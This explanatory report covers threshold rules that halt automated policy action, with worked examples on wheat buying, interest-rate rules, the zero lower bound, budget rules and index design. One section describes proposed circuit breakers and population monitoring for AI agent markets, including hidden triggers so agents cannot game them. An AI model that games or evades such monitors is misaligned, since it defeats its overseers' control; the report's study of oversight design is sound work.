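# Threshold rules that automatically halt or limit AI-driven policy action: design, feedback dynamics and evidence

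## What a threshold restriction on automated policy is

A threshold restriction is a rule that halts or limits an automated system when a measured quantity passes a set level. Stock exchanges have long paused trading in this way after steep price moves, and researchers have recently proposed similar rules for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In public policy, such a rule restricts automated policy action, meaning a rate change, purchase, payment or order that a program decides on and carries out without anyone approving each case. Designing the rule is difficult mostly because these actions alter the conditions that trigger them.

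In an invented example, a national food agency uses a program to buy wheat for its reserve. The program's forecast uses rising prices as an early sign of shortage, so it buys more when the price goes up. The agency has set a reference price for the season, and every evening a second, much simpler program calculates how far the market price is above it. One Thursday the gap is 8.3%, which is over the 8% limit, so the buying program stops. Two purchasing officers take over and buy the same tonnage every morning, whatever the price. The program starts again once the gap has stayed under 4% for three days in a row.

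Every rule of this kind has five parts:

- The index is the measured quantity, single or composite, on which the rule depends. For the wheat agency it is the percentage gap between the market price and the reference price.
- The threshold is the index level at which the rule takes effect, in this case 8%.
- The restriction is what the rule does to the automated action. The agency halts it. A milder rule would slow the orders or cap their size, and a harsher one would reverse them by selling the wheat back.
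- The condition for resuming says when the restriction ends: three days below 4%.
- The fallback rule is the simpler procedure, or the people, that act in the meantime. Here it is the two officers and their fixed tonnage.

If an agency leaves out part of a restriction, a default takes its place. For example, if it names no fallback rule, nobody buys wheat once the restriction halts automated buying.

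### Feedback, delay and spirals

Feedback occurs when an action changes the conditions that prompted it. The wheat program buys because the price rose, its buying raises the price further, and the next forecast starts from that higher price. This is amplifying action, which pushes the index further from normal after a shock. Selling from the reserve when wheat was expensive would be dampening action, which pushes the index back toward normal.

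How much harm amplifying action does depends on its strength. Suppose a bad harvest report puts wheat 4% above the reference price, and suppose that with no program in the market half of any gap would close by the next day. Write x(t) for the gap on day t, and g for the share of today's gap that the program's trades add to tomorrow's. Then:

x(t+1) = (0.5 + g) · x(t)

With g at 0.3, the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2, then 2.6, and keeps shrinking. The program makes the shock last longer, but it still dies out. With g at 0.7, the gap grows from 4 to 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 and then 8.3, and the rule trips on the fourth day after the report. This is a spiral, in which each response to the index drives it further in the same direction. In this market, amplifying action turns into a spiral once g passes 0.5, because the program then adds to the gap faster than other traders close it.

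The halt sets g to zero, and the gap falls to 4.1%, then 2.1%, 1.0% and 0.5%. But if the agency restarts the same program unchanged, the gap grows again and is back above 8% sixteen trading days later.

Delay can destabilize even a program that pushes in the right direction. If the program trades strongly against the gap, with g at −1.2, and acts on today's price, it overshoots, but the gap still shrinks in size, from 4 to −2.8, 2.0 and −1.4. If its figures arrive a day late, the gap instead runs 4, 2, −3.8, −4.3, 2.4, 6.4, 0.3 and −7.5. The swings get wider, and the program causes each one by correcting for the one before.

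Markets with many automated traders can show both patterns. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a market where shopping agents all switch at once to a seller that trims its price. The seller raises its price as demand surges, the agents move together to whoever is now cheapest, and the cycle repeats. The framework's example of movement in one direction is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion in value and algorithmic trading was one contributor. Zhang (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and central banks*, a speech for the Bank for International Settlements, warns that something similar could happen if many institutions adopt comparable AI models and all sell during the same period of market stress.

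A halt can also make things worse. Suppose panicky millers in a wheat market would widen any gap by 10% a day, but a selling program more than offsets them. If a new shock pushes the gap past 8%, the rule that rescued the first agency halts the program. Nothing else is holding the price down, so the halt sets off a spiral.

### What central banks automate today

Central banks use AI to inform decisions, but none appears to let a model change an interest rate or place an order without human approval. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) describes machine-learning tools at the European Central Bank that forecast inflation and assess inflation risks in real time. Zhang reports that the Bank of Canada uses AI models to follow economic activity, the demand for banknotes and sentiment in key sectors, and calls human judgment indispensable.

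Computers at tax and benefit offices adjust many payments by fixed formula without anyone approving each one, so simple forms of automated policy action are common. Letting a learned model choose the amounts would be a much bigger step.

Mustacchi doubts that the distinction between supporting a decision and making one is as reassuring as it sounds. A model that affects which risks a committee considers has already shaped the outcome, even if humans cast every vote. This is a particular problem for threshold rules, because if a committee simply follows the forecast, a feedback spiral may run through the model even though there is no automated action for a rule to halt.

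Some people want to go much further. *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports with approval a November 2026 *New York Times* essay by Sebastian Mallaby, which argues that the time for an "algorithmic Fed" has come and names the system Milton. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, has asked for much less. He expects AI to "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy", but by improving forecasts, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made*. In Britain, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

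### Interest-rate rules learned in simulation

The nearest thing to an AI central bank exists only inside simulated economies, and the usual yardstick there is the Taylor rule. The economist John Taylor showed in 1993 that a simple formula described the Federal Reserve's actual decisions quite well:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation and π* is the inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy produces more than it can sustain, and r* is the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. With r* and the target both at 2%, inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, the formula gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5%. The Taylor rule dampens inflation by raising the rate 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, which makes borrowing more expensive even after allowing for inflation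 and so slows spending.

Reinforcement learning searches for a better policy rule by trial and error. A program observes the state of the economy, sets an interest rate, receives a score for what happens next, and adjusts its behaviour over many rounds. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, applied this method to the United States. They first used quarterly data for 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and the output gap respond to interest rates, once with linear equations and once with a neural network, which fitted the data 35% better. Then they had a program set interest rates in the estimated economy, with a score that fell as inflation and the output gap moved away from their targets.

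In a replay of history, the learned rules performed better than both common Taylor-type rules and the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. In the neural-network economy, the linear rules reduced the central bank's loss, which is its penalty for missing its targets, by more than 35%, and the nonlinear rules reduced it by more than 43%.

Those large gains assume that the economy's equations stay the same when the central bank changes its rule. Real firms and workers would notice the new rule and set prices and wages differently. Robert Lucas made this objection famous in 1976, and Hinterlang and Tänzer also raise it. They partly answer it by testing their linear rules in eleven other models of the economy, where those rules generally kept things steadier than the common rules did. They did not test the nonlinear rules, which had shown the bigger gain, in those models. The data also end in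 mid-2007, just before the financial crisis, so the program did not train on any quarter like those of 2008, when a threshold would be most needed.

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods on US data from 1955 to 2025. In the standard version, the program could raise or lower the interest rate by half a point each quarter, or hold it. Tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, did best. It sorts the state of the economy into 1,512 boxes and keeps a running score for each possible move in each box. Its average result was −615, where closer to zero is better, compared with −681 for a deep neural network and −683 for the Taylor rule.

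This ranking deserves little weight because results varied so widely from run to run that Wang and colleagues rate the lead over the neural network as negligible. The more telling result is the −715 from never changing the interest rate for up to twenty years. That is only about 5% worse than following the Taylor rule, so a clever rule can gain very little in this simulated economy. One learning method, SARSA, did worse than never changing the rate.

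Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet ready to guide monetary policy directly. They trained and tested every method in the same estimated model, and they acknowledge that this mostly measures how well a program optimises under known conditions. The results provide little evidence about how the methods would handle structural breaks, rare events or feedback caused by the policy itself. Threshold rules are meant for those situations, so the simulations cannot show how often a central bank's learned policy would need to be halted.

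Rawat (2026) also warns, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign. That seems a fair argument for putting the threshold on outcomes such as prices or inflation, which an authority can measure without understanding the program.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Two recent proposals for automatic halts concern populations of AI agents that trade with and delegate to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents, before any single system has it. It proposes keeping the agents inside a controlled market with circuit breakers.

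Their scheme specifies some of the five parts more fully than others. Its candidate indices include a sudden rise in the frequency of transactions, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which new tools appear. In the lowest tier of restriction, the market raises transaction costs or limits requests for particular fast-moving agents; in the highest, it pauses all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes after overseers have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Unlike the wheat agency's condition, this one depends on a diagnosis rather than on the index, so a halt could last as long as the investigation. The scheme gives no threshold levels, and its fallback rule lets essential activity continue without defining what counts as essential.

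Reid and colleagues propose two controls for agents that destabilise a market by acting in unison. One is to require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, which gives sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond. The other is to monitor the whole population of agents and impose pauses or rate limits when too many switch marketplaces together or their actions become too closely correlated. Such a pattern would not be visible in any single company's logs.

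The delay may help with some agents and do harm with others. Reid and colleagues expect it to slow and damp the feedback, which is plausible for amplifying agents because each round of the spiral takes longer. But in the wheat example, a one-day delay was enough to make a dampening program cause widening swings. A delay applied to every agent would also hold back the stabilising ones.

Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop a failure alone once it spreads across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal cover an operator would have for ordering a general halt. A public authority that runs its own buying program has an easier task because it can always switch that program off, though it cannot switch off the private agents that trade in the same market.

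Both proposals take the idea from finance. Reid and colleagues call financial circuit breakers the canonical model, while Tomašev and colleagues make the link only by citing a 2019 survey of trading halts by Sifat and Mohamad. Exchanges publish their thresholds, but Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring from the agents, and Reid and colleagues want hidden triggers for at least some of their circuit breakers, so that agents cannot game them.

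Neither proposal includes a trial on working agents. Exchanges have recorded decades of trading halts, with prices before and after each one. These records are the closest available evidence on how traders, human or automated, behave around a threshold.

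## Checking whether the automated action dampens or amplifies shocks

An agency has to find out whether its program dampens or amplifies shocks before it chooses an index or a threshold. The 8% limit helped when it stopped the wheat-buying program but did harm when it stopped the selling program. Two examples with round numbers show the difference. In both, the index measures the deviation from normal, and the rule halts the automated action whenever the deviation is above 5.

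In case A, the automated action dampens shocks. A deviation would grow by 10% each period without the action (a factor of 1.1), but shrinks by 20% with it (a factor of 0.8). In case B, the action amplifies shocks. A deviation would shrink by 20% each period without the action, but grows by 10% with it.

| Case | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
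| A, with the rule | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| A, with the rule | 6 | 6.6 | 7.26 | 7.99 | 8.78 | 9.66 |
| A, without the rule | 6 | 4.8 | 3.84 | 3.07 | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| B, with the rule | 4 | 4.4 | 4.84 | 5.32 | 4.26 | 4.69 |
| B, without the rule | 4 | 4.4 | 4.84 | 5.32 | 5.86 | 6.44 |

In case A, the economy would recover from a shock of any size without the rule. The rule has no effect on small shocks, which the program was already handling, but it turns every shock above 5 into a runaway. The index then never comes back down, so the halt never ends.

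In case B, the rule keeps the deviation between 4 and 5.5, where it would otherwise grow without limit, though the program keeps switching on and off near the threshold. Even in this case, scrapping the program would work better than halting it, because the deviation would die out.

Lowering the threshold as a precaution can also make the system either safer or less safe. Lowering it from 5 to 3 makes case B safer, because the deviation now stays below 3.3. In case A, the same change causes a shock of 4, which used to be harmless, to grow out of control as well.

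### The lower bound on interest rates

Central banks have long dealt with something close to case A. They fight a slump by cutting interest rates, but they cannot cut them far below zero, because people can hold cash instead, which earns no interest and costs little to keep. This lower bound works like a rule that halts rate cuts in a deep slump, although nobody designed it as a safety rule.

With r* and the inflation target both at 2%, inflation at −1% and an output gap of −4%, the Taylor rule sets the interest rate at 2 − 1 − 1.5 − 2, or −2.5%. The zero lower bound stops the central bank 2.5 points short of that. When the bank can still follow the rule, a one-point fall in inflation makes loans half a point cheaper after inflation. Once the rate is stuck at zero, the same fall makes them more expensive. A loan that costs 1% after inflation when inflation is −1% costs 2% when inflation is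 −2%. People then borrow and spend less, which lowers inflation further.

The US interest rate was at the zero lower bound from December 2008 to December 2015, and again from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic until March 2022. *The Zero Lower Bound Remains a Medium-Term Risk* (2025), an analysis on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, used market prices from May 2025 to estimate the chance that the rate would be back at the bound as about 1% in two years and about 9% in seven. Switzerland is at the bound now. The Swiss National Bank kept its rate at 0% and said it was willing to intervene in the currency market as needed, according to its *Monetary policy assessment of 24 September 2026*.

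### How a good rule can lead into deflation

Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999), in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, argued that the bound can cause trouble even without a large shock. They begin with a relation that holds whenever inflation and interest rates are both steady:

R = r + π

Here R is the interest rate, π is inflation and r is the after-inflation return that savers require. The central bank's rule gives a second relation between R and π. An economy can settle only where both relations hold.

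With a required return of 2%, a target of 2% and an output gap of zero, the Taylor rule becomes R = 4 + 1.5(π − 2), with a floor at zero, and the savers' relation is R = 2 + π. Both give an interest rate of 4% at the target. Below the target, the rule cuts the rate by 1.5 points for each point that inflation falls, while the savers' relation falls by only one point, so the rule's rate is the lower of the two. But the rule reaches its floor when inflation is about −0.7%, while the savers' relation keeps falling and reaches zero at −2%. The economy therefore has a second steady state, with prices falling by 2% a year and the interest rate stuck at zero. Any rule that responds more than one for one to inflation at the target, never goes below zero and never raises rates as inflation falls has a second steady state of this kind.

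In the simplest version of the model, where output is fixed and prices adjust at once, the economy can slide from the first resting place to the second. Suppose inflation is 1%. The rule then sets a rate of 2.5%, which gives savers 1.5% after inflation when they require 2%. They will accept the lower return only if they expect spending to be worth more to them later. In this model, spending is worth more to people when they hold more money. They will hold more money only if interest rates fall, and the central bank lowers rates only if inflation falls. An expected fall in inflation is therefore consistent with everyone's behaviour and can come true.

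Benhabib and colleagues then made prices slow to adjust and fitted the model to US averages since 1960 (an interest rate of 6% and inflation of 4.2%). The second steady state had inflation of 0.7%. Infinitely many paths starting arbitrarily close to the target led either to that steady state or to an endless cycle. On the path they plotted, inflation ranged between 0.7% and 5.7%. The result held under a steeper policy rule, a lower inflation target and several other changes.

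In that fitted version, the interest rate settles at about 2.5% without ever reaching zero. At that level, the central bank moves the rate by only 0.63 points for each point of inflation. The trap arises because the central bank's response weakens as the rate falls, so a cap that only reduces the action of a program that dampens shocks could do damage similar to that of a full halt.

The paper proves that such paths are possible, not that they are likely. It assumes that people foresee the whole path and all settle on the same one. *Liquidity traps, learning and stagnation* (Evans, Guse and Honkapohja, 2008) instead models people as learning from experience. In that model, the target is stable after small shocks, but large pessimistic shocks to expectations can set off a spiral of falling prices and output, almost exactly as in case A.

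Their remedy is a threshold that triggers more action. If normal policy would let inflation fall below a chosen level, the authorities switch to aggressive monetary and fiscal measures that keep it above that level. *Monetary and Fiscal Policy under Learning*, which reports the same findings, calls these "inflation threshold policies". Setting the threshold for output instead of inflation was not enough to prevent the spiral.

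### Why US inflation did not spiral after 2008

One objection is that the United States spent seven years at the lower bound on interest rates without this happening. The economist John Cochrane argues this most forcefully in *Michelson-Morley, Fisher, and Occam* (2018). Older Keynesian models predicted a deflationary spiral once interest rates could no longer respond, and newer ones, in which expectations can fulfil themselves, predicted volatile inflation. Inflation remained stable, if anything more so than before.

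Cochrane compares the central bank to a seal balancing a ball on its nose. While the seal is doing well, nobody can tell whether the ball would fall if the seal stopped moving. After 2008 the central bank had to stop changing rates, and inflation stayed stable. Cochrane claims that a deviation in inflation shrinks if left alone, so halting rate changes does little harm. He argues that fiscal policy anchors prices because the value of money depends on whether people expect future budget surpluses to cover the government's debt.

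*On the Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Zero Lower Bound Constraint* (Debortoli, Galí and Gambetti, 2020) compared the US economy from 2009 to 2015, when the Federal Reserve's short-term interest rate was near zero and could hardly be cut further, with the rest of the period from 1984 to 2018. Core consumer price inflation was about half as volatile while the rate was near zero, and GDP growth was 8% less volatile. Hours worked varied 32% more, but 26% less when the quarters of the Great Recession were excluded. Long-term interest rates responded to shocks much as they had before. The usual explanation is that the Federal Reserve kept acting by other means. It bought nearly $3 trillion of bonds and mortgage securities, which pushes long-term rates down, and gave guidance that its short-term rate would stay low.

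Debortoli and colleagues say this is consistent with guidance and purchases having replaced rate cuts, but does not prove it. Quiet inflation fits Cochrane's theory equally well. They also warn that the bound might matter a great deal in a country that did not use such substitutes.

*Testing the effectiveness of unconventional monetary policy* (Ikeda, Li and colleagues, 2020) provides a sharper test of whether unconventional policy fully replaced rate cuts. If it had, adding the short-term rate to a statistical model that already includes long-term rates should not improve the model. The results are strong evidence against full replacement in both the United States and Japan. When short-term rates were at their lower bound, the effect of monetary policy on inflation and output within the first quarter was weaker than that of ordinary rate changes, by more than 15% in the United States and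 more than 50% in Japan. Over one and two years the effect was stronger, except on US output.

The substitutes worked, but late. This weakens Cochrane's reading of the episode, because it was not a clean test of an economy with its stabiliser switched off. But the episode does not show that prices would have spiralled without the purchases.

Cochrane thinks it implausible that central banks everywhere, even in Japan, bought just the right amount of bonds to offset a looming spiral. This seems less of a coincidence if they were adjusting their purchases and guidance in response to inflation news, as a stabiliser does.

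Estimates of the damage also differ widely. Debortoli and colleagues cite Gust and co-authors, who attribute 30% of the fall in US output during the Great Recession to the bound, with large uncertainty. Debortoli and colleagues also cite simulations by Del Negro and co-authors in which output would have fallen by 6% without the unconventional measures, with the bound explaining about half of that fall.

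In the best-studied case of a halted stabiliser, committees improvised a replacement. An agency that halts a dampening program without people ready to do this cannot count on the same result.

### Budget rules that raise taxes in a slump

Fiscal rules can also amplify shocks. When incomes fall, tax revenue falls too, and a government that borrows to cover the shortfall leaves people with more money, so the tax system acts as an automatic stabiliser. A balanced-budget rule forbids that borrowing by setting a threshold at a deficit of zero. Once revenue falls short, the government has to raise tax rates or cut spending while the economy is shrinking.

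Suppose a government that must balance its budget spends 30 and taxes a national income of 100 at 30%. If income drops to 95, the rate has to rise to 31.6%. If the higher rate discourages work and income slips to 93, the rate has to rise again, to 32.3%. At a fixed rate, tax revenue would have fallen with income and dampened the shock, but the balanced-budget rule forces rate increases that amplify it. Every US state except Vermont has some form of balanced-budget provision, as do several European countries.

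Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1997), in *Balanced-budget rules, distortionary taxes, and aggregate instability*, showed that a balanced-budget rule could also start a slump without an outside shock. Huang, Meng and Xue (2017), in *Balanced-budget rules and aggregate instability*, explain the mechanism. When people expect higher taxes on wages, they work less. Firms use less capital as a result, and output falls. The government must then raise the tax rate to cover its fixed spending, which confirms the expectation. An expectation of lower taxes fulfils itself in the same way.

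This happens only if output responds strongly enough to labour and tax rates lie in a certain range. With standard values for the economy and no public debt, the formulas in Huang and colleagues give a range of roughly 30% to 75% of wages. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe found that plausible tax rates for the United States and other large rich countries fell inside the unstable range.

Later work cast doubt on this. Most governments that debate a balanced budget already have large debts. Interest rates fall in a slump, so their interest bills fall too, which reduces the need to raise taxes. In the formulas, a debt of 60% of GDP raises the bottom of the unstable range from 30% to about 38%. Accounting for actual debts eliminated the instability in the countries that Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe had studied. Revenue from consumption taxes had a similar stabilizing effect.

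Huang and colleagues defend the original result by letting firms choose how hard to run their machines. Firms run them harder in a boom, which makes output more responsive to labour. The extra wear also reduces the return on capital, so interest rates and the government's interest bill move less. With debt at 60% of GDP, the bottom of the unstable range drops from about 38% to about 14%, and the instability returns in all the countries studied.

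These results come from calibrated models, and none shows a self-fulfilling tax spiral in actual data. The older criticism, that balanced-budget rules deepen slumps that have already begun, requires much weaker assumptions. The dispute does show that it can be hard to tell from a rule's text whether its feedback dampens or amplifies shocks. The answer changed when the modellers added public debt, and changed back when they let factories vary their pace.

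### Finding the sign before deployment

An agency can first work out on paper how the program responds when the index rises and whether that response pushes the index up or down. A program that buys wheat when its price rises fails this check, because its purchases push the price up further. The check covers only direct effects, so it would miss feedback through taxpayers' expectations or banks' profits.

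The next step is usually to look at past data, but both sides of the argument about the zero bound warn that such data can mislead. In Cochrane's analogy, a ball balanced by a seal looks stable whether or not it is. Benhabib and colleagues point out that on their paths into the trap, inflation fluctuates around the target for a long time, so an economist looking at the data might well conclude that policy was working while the economy was heading into the trap. A long calm record with the program running is therefore weak evidence of what happens when it stops.

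Switching the program off on random days, while the index is close to normal, is more informative. The agency can then compare how deviations change with the program on and off. The days have to be random because if the program stopped only when the index was high, the comparison would mix up the effect of the halt with the effect of a bad day. The risk of a pause is small even in case A, where pausing for one period at a deviation of 2 leaves the deviation at 2.2 instead of 1.6.

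Testing a program running at full size takes a manageable number of days. Suppose news moves the index at random by about 1 point a day and a typical deviation is 2 points. With fifty days on and fifty days off, the standard error of the difference between the two growth factors would be about 0.1, small enough to detect the gap of 0.3 in cases A and B.

A small pilot can show that a program forecasts well and makes few errors, but it reveals almost nothing about the program's feedback. At a tenth of full size, the program would change the growth factor by only 0.03, and the agency would need a hundred times as many days, or about forty years of trading, to detect the change. This makes it very hard to measure the feedback before full deployment.

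Simulation can fill part of the gap. Hinterlang and Tänzer's check of their linear interest-rate rules in eleven other models is worth copying, because the direction of an effect is more believable when it holds across rival models than when it depends on a single set of equations. Some runs should also start far from normal conditions. In Benhabib and colleagues' model, the economy appears to have a single stable outcome close to the target, and the paths into deflation show up only when the analysis covers the whole range of inflation.

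Forced outages also provide evidence. One example is the years when interest rates were at the zero bound. Ikeda and colleagues used a statistical method that compares how an economy behaves with and without a tool available, and the same method could apply to any program that has been down for a while. It would face the same difficulty it did in their study, because other people and programs usually step in during an outage.

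### When the sign changes under stress

All these checks become harder if an action dampens small shocks and amplifies large ones. Interest-rate cuts may behave this way. *The Reversal Interest Rate* (Abadi, Brunnermeier and Koby, 2023) presents a model in which cuts increase lending until rates reach a certain level, below which further cuts reduce it. Very low rates reduce banks' profit margins and therefore their net worth, and banks with less net worth lend less. Keeping rates low for too long also reduces lending, because the lost profits eventually outweigh the gains banks made on their existing assets when rates first fell.

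The question became practical when central banks in Sweden, Denmark, Switzerland, the euro area and Japan cut rates below zero. *The Reversal Interest Rate* suggests that the true lower bound on monetary policy is the rate at which further cuts start to reduce lending. If so, a rule that halts cuts at that rate would be well placed, while one that halts them at zero might act too early or too late.

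Suppose a deviation left alone shrinks by 5% a period. The automated action makes it shrink by 20% a period while it is below 7, but grow by 10% once it is above 7. Without a halt, the program drives a deviation of 8 up to 8.8 and then 9.7. A halt above 7 lets it fall to 7.6, 7.2 and then 6.9, where the program can safely resume. Setting the halt at 5 instead causes a modest delay, because a deviation of 6 takes four periods to fall below the threshold, when the program would have done it in one. But if deviations left alone grow by 10%, as in case A, a halt at 5 stops the program between 5 and 7, where it could still have prevented runaway growth. Above 7, neither running the program nor halting it brings the index down, so the agency needs another stabiliser.

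AI trading agents that deepen crashes may pose the same problem if they steady prices on ordinary days. An agency that paused them at random when markets were near normal would correctly find that they dampen shocks on those days, but it would miss their effect in a crash. The agency could schedule pauses at larger deviations, but pausing is most dangerous then if the agents turn out to dampen those too.

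Economists have not settled the matter even for interest rates. In *The Reversal Interest Rate: A Critical Review*, Repullo examined a 2018 version of the argument and found that rate cuts can reduce lending only if a capital limit constrains the bank and the bank is a net investor in debt securities, as banks with many deposits typically are. The limit in that version depended on the bank's future capital. When Repullo replaced it with a standard capital requirement, which depends on current capital, the reversal rate disappeared.

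## Choosing the index that trips the rule

Once an agency knows what a halt would do, it needs an index that shows when to halt. The index should move before the harm occurs, be available quickly and need little revision. It should be hard for people with money at stake to manipulate. It should also keep its meaning once policy depends on it, which is often the hardest requirement to meet.

The wheat agency can update its price gap quickly, because the market price is available every evening and nobody revises it. But a large trader could manipulate the gap by pushing the closing price past the threshold with one late order. The agency could make that more expensive by using the day's median price. The amount of grain in store is harder to fake and may fall weeks before the price rises, but warehouses might report it only once a month and correct their figures later.

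A lagging index can be very costly. Since 1992, US regulators have had to restrict a bank's activities as its book capital (the accounting value of what it owns minus what it owes) falls. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), the commercial banks that failed in the financial crisis still had positive book capital, on average, when regulators closed them, yet losses on those banks averaged around 25% of their assets. The rule took effect too late because the accounts had lagged behind the banks' real condition.

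### Unemployment thresholds that lost their meaning

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve promised to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead stayed at or below 2.5%, and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained steady. The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013, with an unemployment threshold of 7%.

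Unemployment looked like an excellent index because the figures come out every month, change little in revision, and are hard to manipulate. The Fed and the Bank of England both expected the rate to take years to reach their thresholds. US unemployment was 7.7% when the Fed made its promise, and the Fed expected it to stay above 6.5% until about the middle of 2015. British unemployment was 7.8%, and the Bank of England forecast that it would take about three years to fall to 7%.

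By February 2014 the US unemployment rate was 6.7%, and the British rate had reached 7.1% a few months earlier. The Bank of England replaced its threshold that February, and the Fed dropped its own in March. Both rates crossed the old thresholds that spring.

Both economies were weaker than their unemployment rates suggested. In the United States, the rate fell partly because some people stopped looking for work and were no longer counted as unemployed. If 8 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and 2 of them stop looking, the rate falls from 8% to 6.1% without anyone finding a job. In Britain, employment grew quickly while output per worker barely rose, so unemployment fell faster than it normally would have given the recovery in output.

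Both banks had said that crossing the threshold would not automatically raise interest rates. The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015. The Bank of England next changed its rate in August 2016, when it cut it, and first raised it in November 2017. Judged by the banks' later decisions, a program that raised rates as soon as unemployment crossed the threshold would have acted more than a year and a half too early for the Fed and about three and a half years too early for the Bank of England.

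Economists often warn that an index stops working when policy depends on it, because people change their behaviour to influence it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975. The unemployment thresholds failed instead because the relation between unemployment and the strength of the economy changed on its own. An agency therefore has to keep checking what its index means, even if nobody has a reason to game it.

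### Several measures instead of one

The Bank of England replaced its single threshold with a broader assessment of spare capacity and published forecasts for eighteen economic indicators. An automatic rule that used all eighteen would need a formula for combining them, because there would be no committee to weigh them against one another.

Averaging, the obvious way to combine several measures into an index, can hide an extreme reading in one of them. Suppose the wheat agency combines the price gap, the number of unfilled orders and the shortfall in stocks, each divided by its usual variation. If the price gap is four times its usual variation and the other two measures are equal to theirs, the average is 2, so a rule with a threshold of 3 would not trip. Using the highest of the three readings would catch the extreme price gap, but then a fault in any one measure could halt the program.

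The agency can also keep one main index and require a second measure to confirm it. Suppose each measure gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet days and catches 90% of real dangers, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that requires both alarms gives a false alarm on only 0.25% of quiet days, but it catches 81% of dangers. A rule that trips on either alarm catches 99% of dangers, but it gives a false alarm on nearly 10% of quiet days.

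The choice between requiring one alarm or both depends on whether the program dampens or amplifies shocks. Either alarm should be enough to halt the wheat-buying program, because a needless halt does little damage. Requiring both is safer for the selling program, where a needless halt can start a spiral.

These gains shrink if the two measures tend to be wrong at the same time, as two measures calculated from the same market price would. The second measure also has to test whatever is doubtful about the first. The central banks' extra conditions mostly concerned inflation, so they could not show that unemployment had become a poor guide to the job market. For the wheat agency, a useful second measure would be the program's share of all wheat purchases. When the price gap is large, a large share suggests that the program is driving the price up, while a small share suggests a bad harvest.

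### When the price already reflects the rule

Market prices respond to news long before accounts or official statistics do, which makes them attractive as an index. But traders know about the rule, and if they expect it to change the price, they trade on that expectation. The price then no longer shows what would happen without the rule.

Suppose the wheat agency wants earlier warning, so it switches its index from today's price to the price for delivery next month. If the buying program keeps running, next month's price will be 10% above the reference price. If the program stops, it will be 6% above. Traders who expect no halt pay 10% over the reference price, which is above the 8% threshold, so the program stops. Traders who expect a halt pay 6% over, which is below the threshold, so the program keeps running. The traders are wrong in both cases, and this happens whenever next month's price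 with the program running would be between 8% and 12% above the reference price.

The selling program has the opposite problem. Suppose next month's gap will be 6% if the program keeps selling and 10% if it stops. If traders expect it to continue, they pay 6% over the reference price and it continues. If they expect a halt, they pay 10% over and trigger one, so a rumour of a halt could be enough to cause it.

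In both examples the index is unreliable over a range of four points because the halt changes the price by four points. A gentler restriction that changed the price by one point would make the index unreliable over a range of only one point.

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analysed this problem for people who use a market price to decide whether to step in, such as bank supervisors and company directors. For example, suppose a supervisor's help would add $2 to the value of a bank's shares. Helping is costly, so the supervisor wants to do it only if a share would otherwise be worth less than $5. If traders know the bank's condition and expect the supervisor to act this way, they set these prices:

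| Value of a share without help | Does the supervisor help? | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | Yes | $5.50 |
| $4.00 | Yes | $6.00 |
| $4.50 | Yes | $6.50 |
| $5.50 | No | $5.50 |
| $6.00 | No | $6.00 |
| $6.50 | No | $6.50 |

A price of $6 could mean a weak bank that traders expect the supervisor to rescue, or a healthy bank. The supervisor cannot tell which from the price alone. If the supervisor then hesitates, the traders' prices are wrong as well.

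The supervisor can solve this with fairly rough information of its own. The two banks that share a price differ by $2 in true value, so the supervisor can distinguish them with an estimate that is never off by more than $1. If examiners value the share at $4.40 and are never off by more than 80 cents, the true value is between $3.60 and $5.20, which rules out $6.

When the possible error is only slightly below $1, the supervisor may still intervene correctly, but may also intervene too often if watching the share price, or too seldom if watching the price of the bank's debt. If the error can exceed $1, no set of prices and decisions is consistent. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

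These results hold even though the traders in the model know the bank's condition perfectly. An agency that wants to learn from the market still has to do its own inspections, however well informed the market is.

In Bond and colleagues' model, watching the prices of both shares and debt also removes the mistaken patterns of intervention when the supervisor's information is moderately good, but not when it is poor. Publishing the supervisor's estimate works under the same conditions, but it might make banks less willing to share information with the supervisor. If traders can also bet on whether the supervisor will intervene, it can carry out its preferred interventions whatever the quality of its own information. The price of that bet shows how much of the share price comes from the expected rescue.

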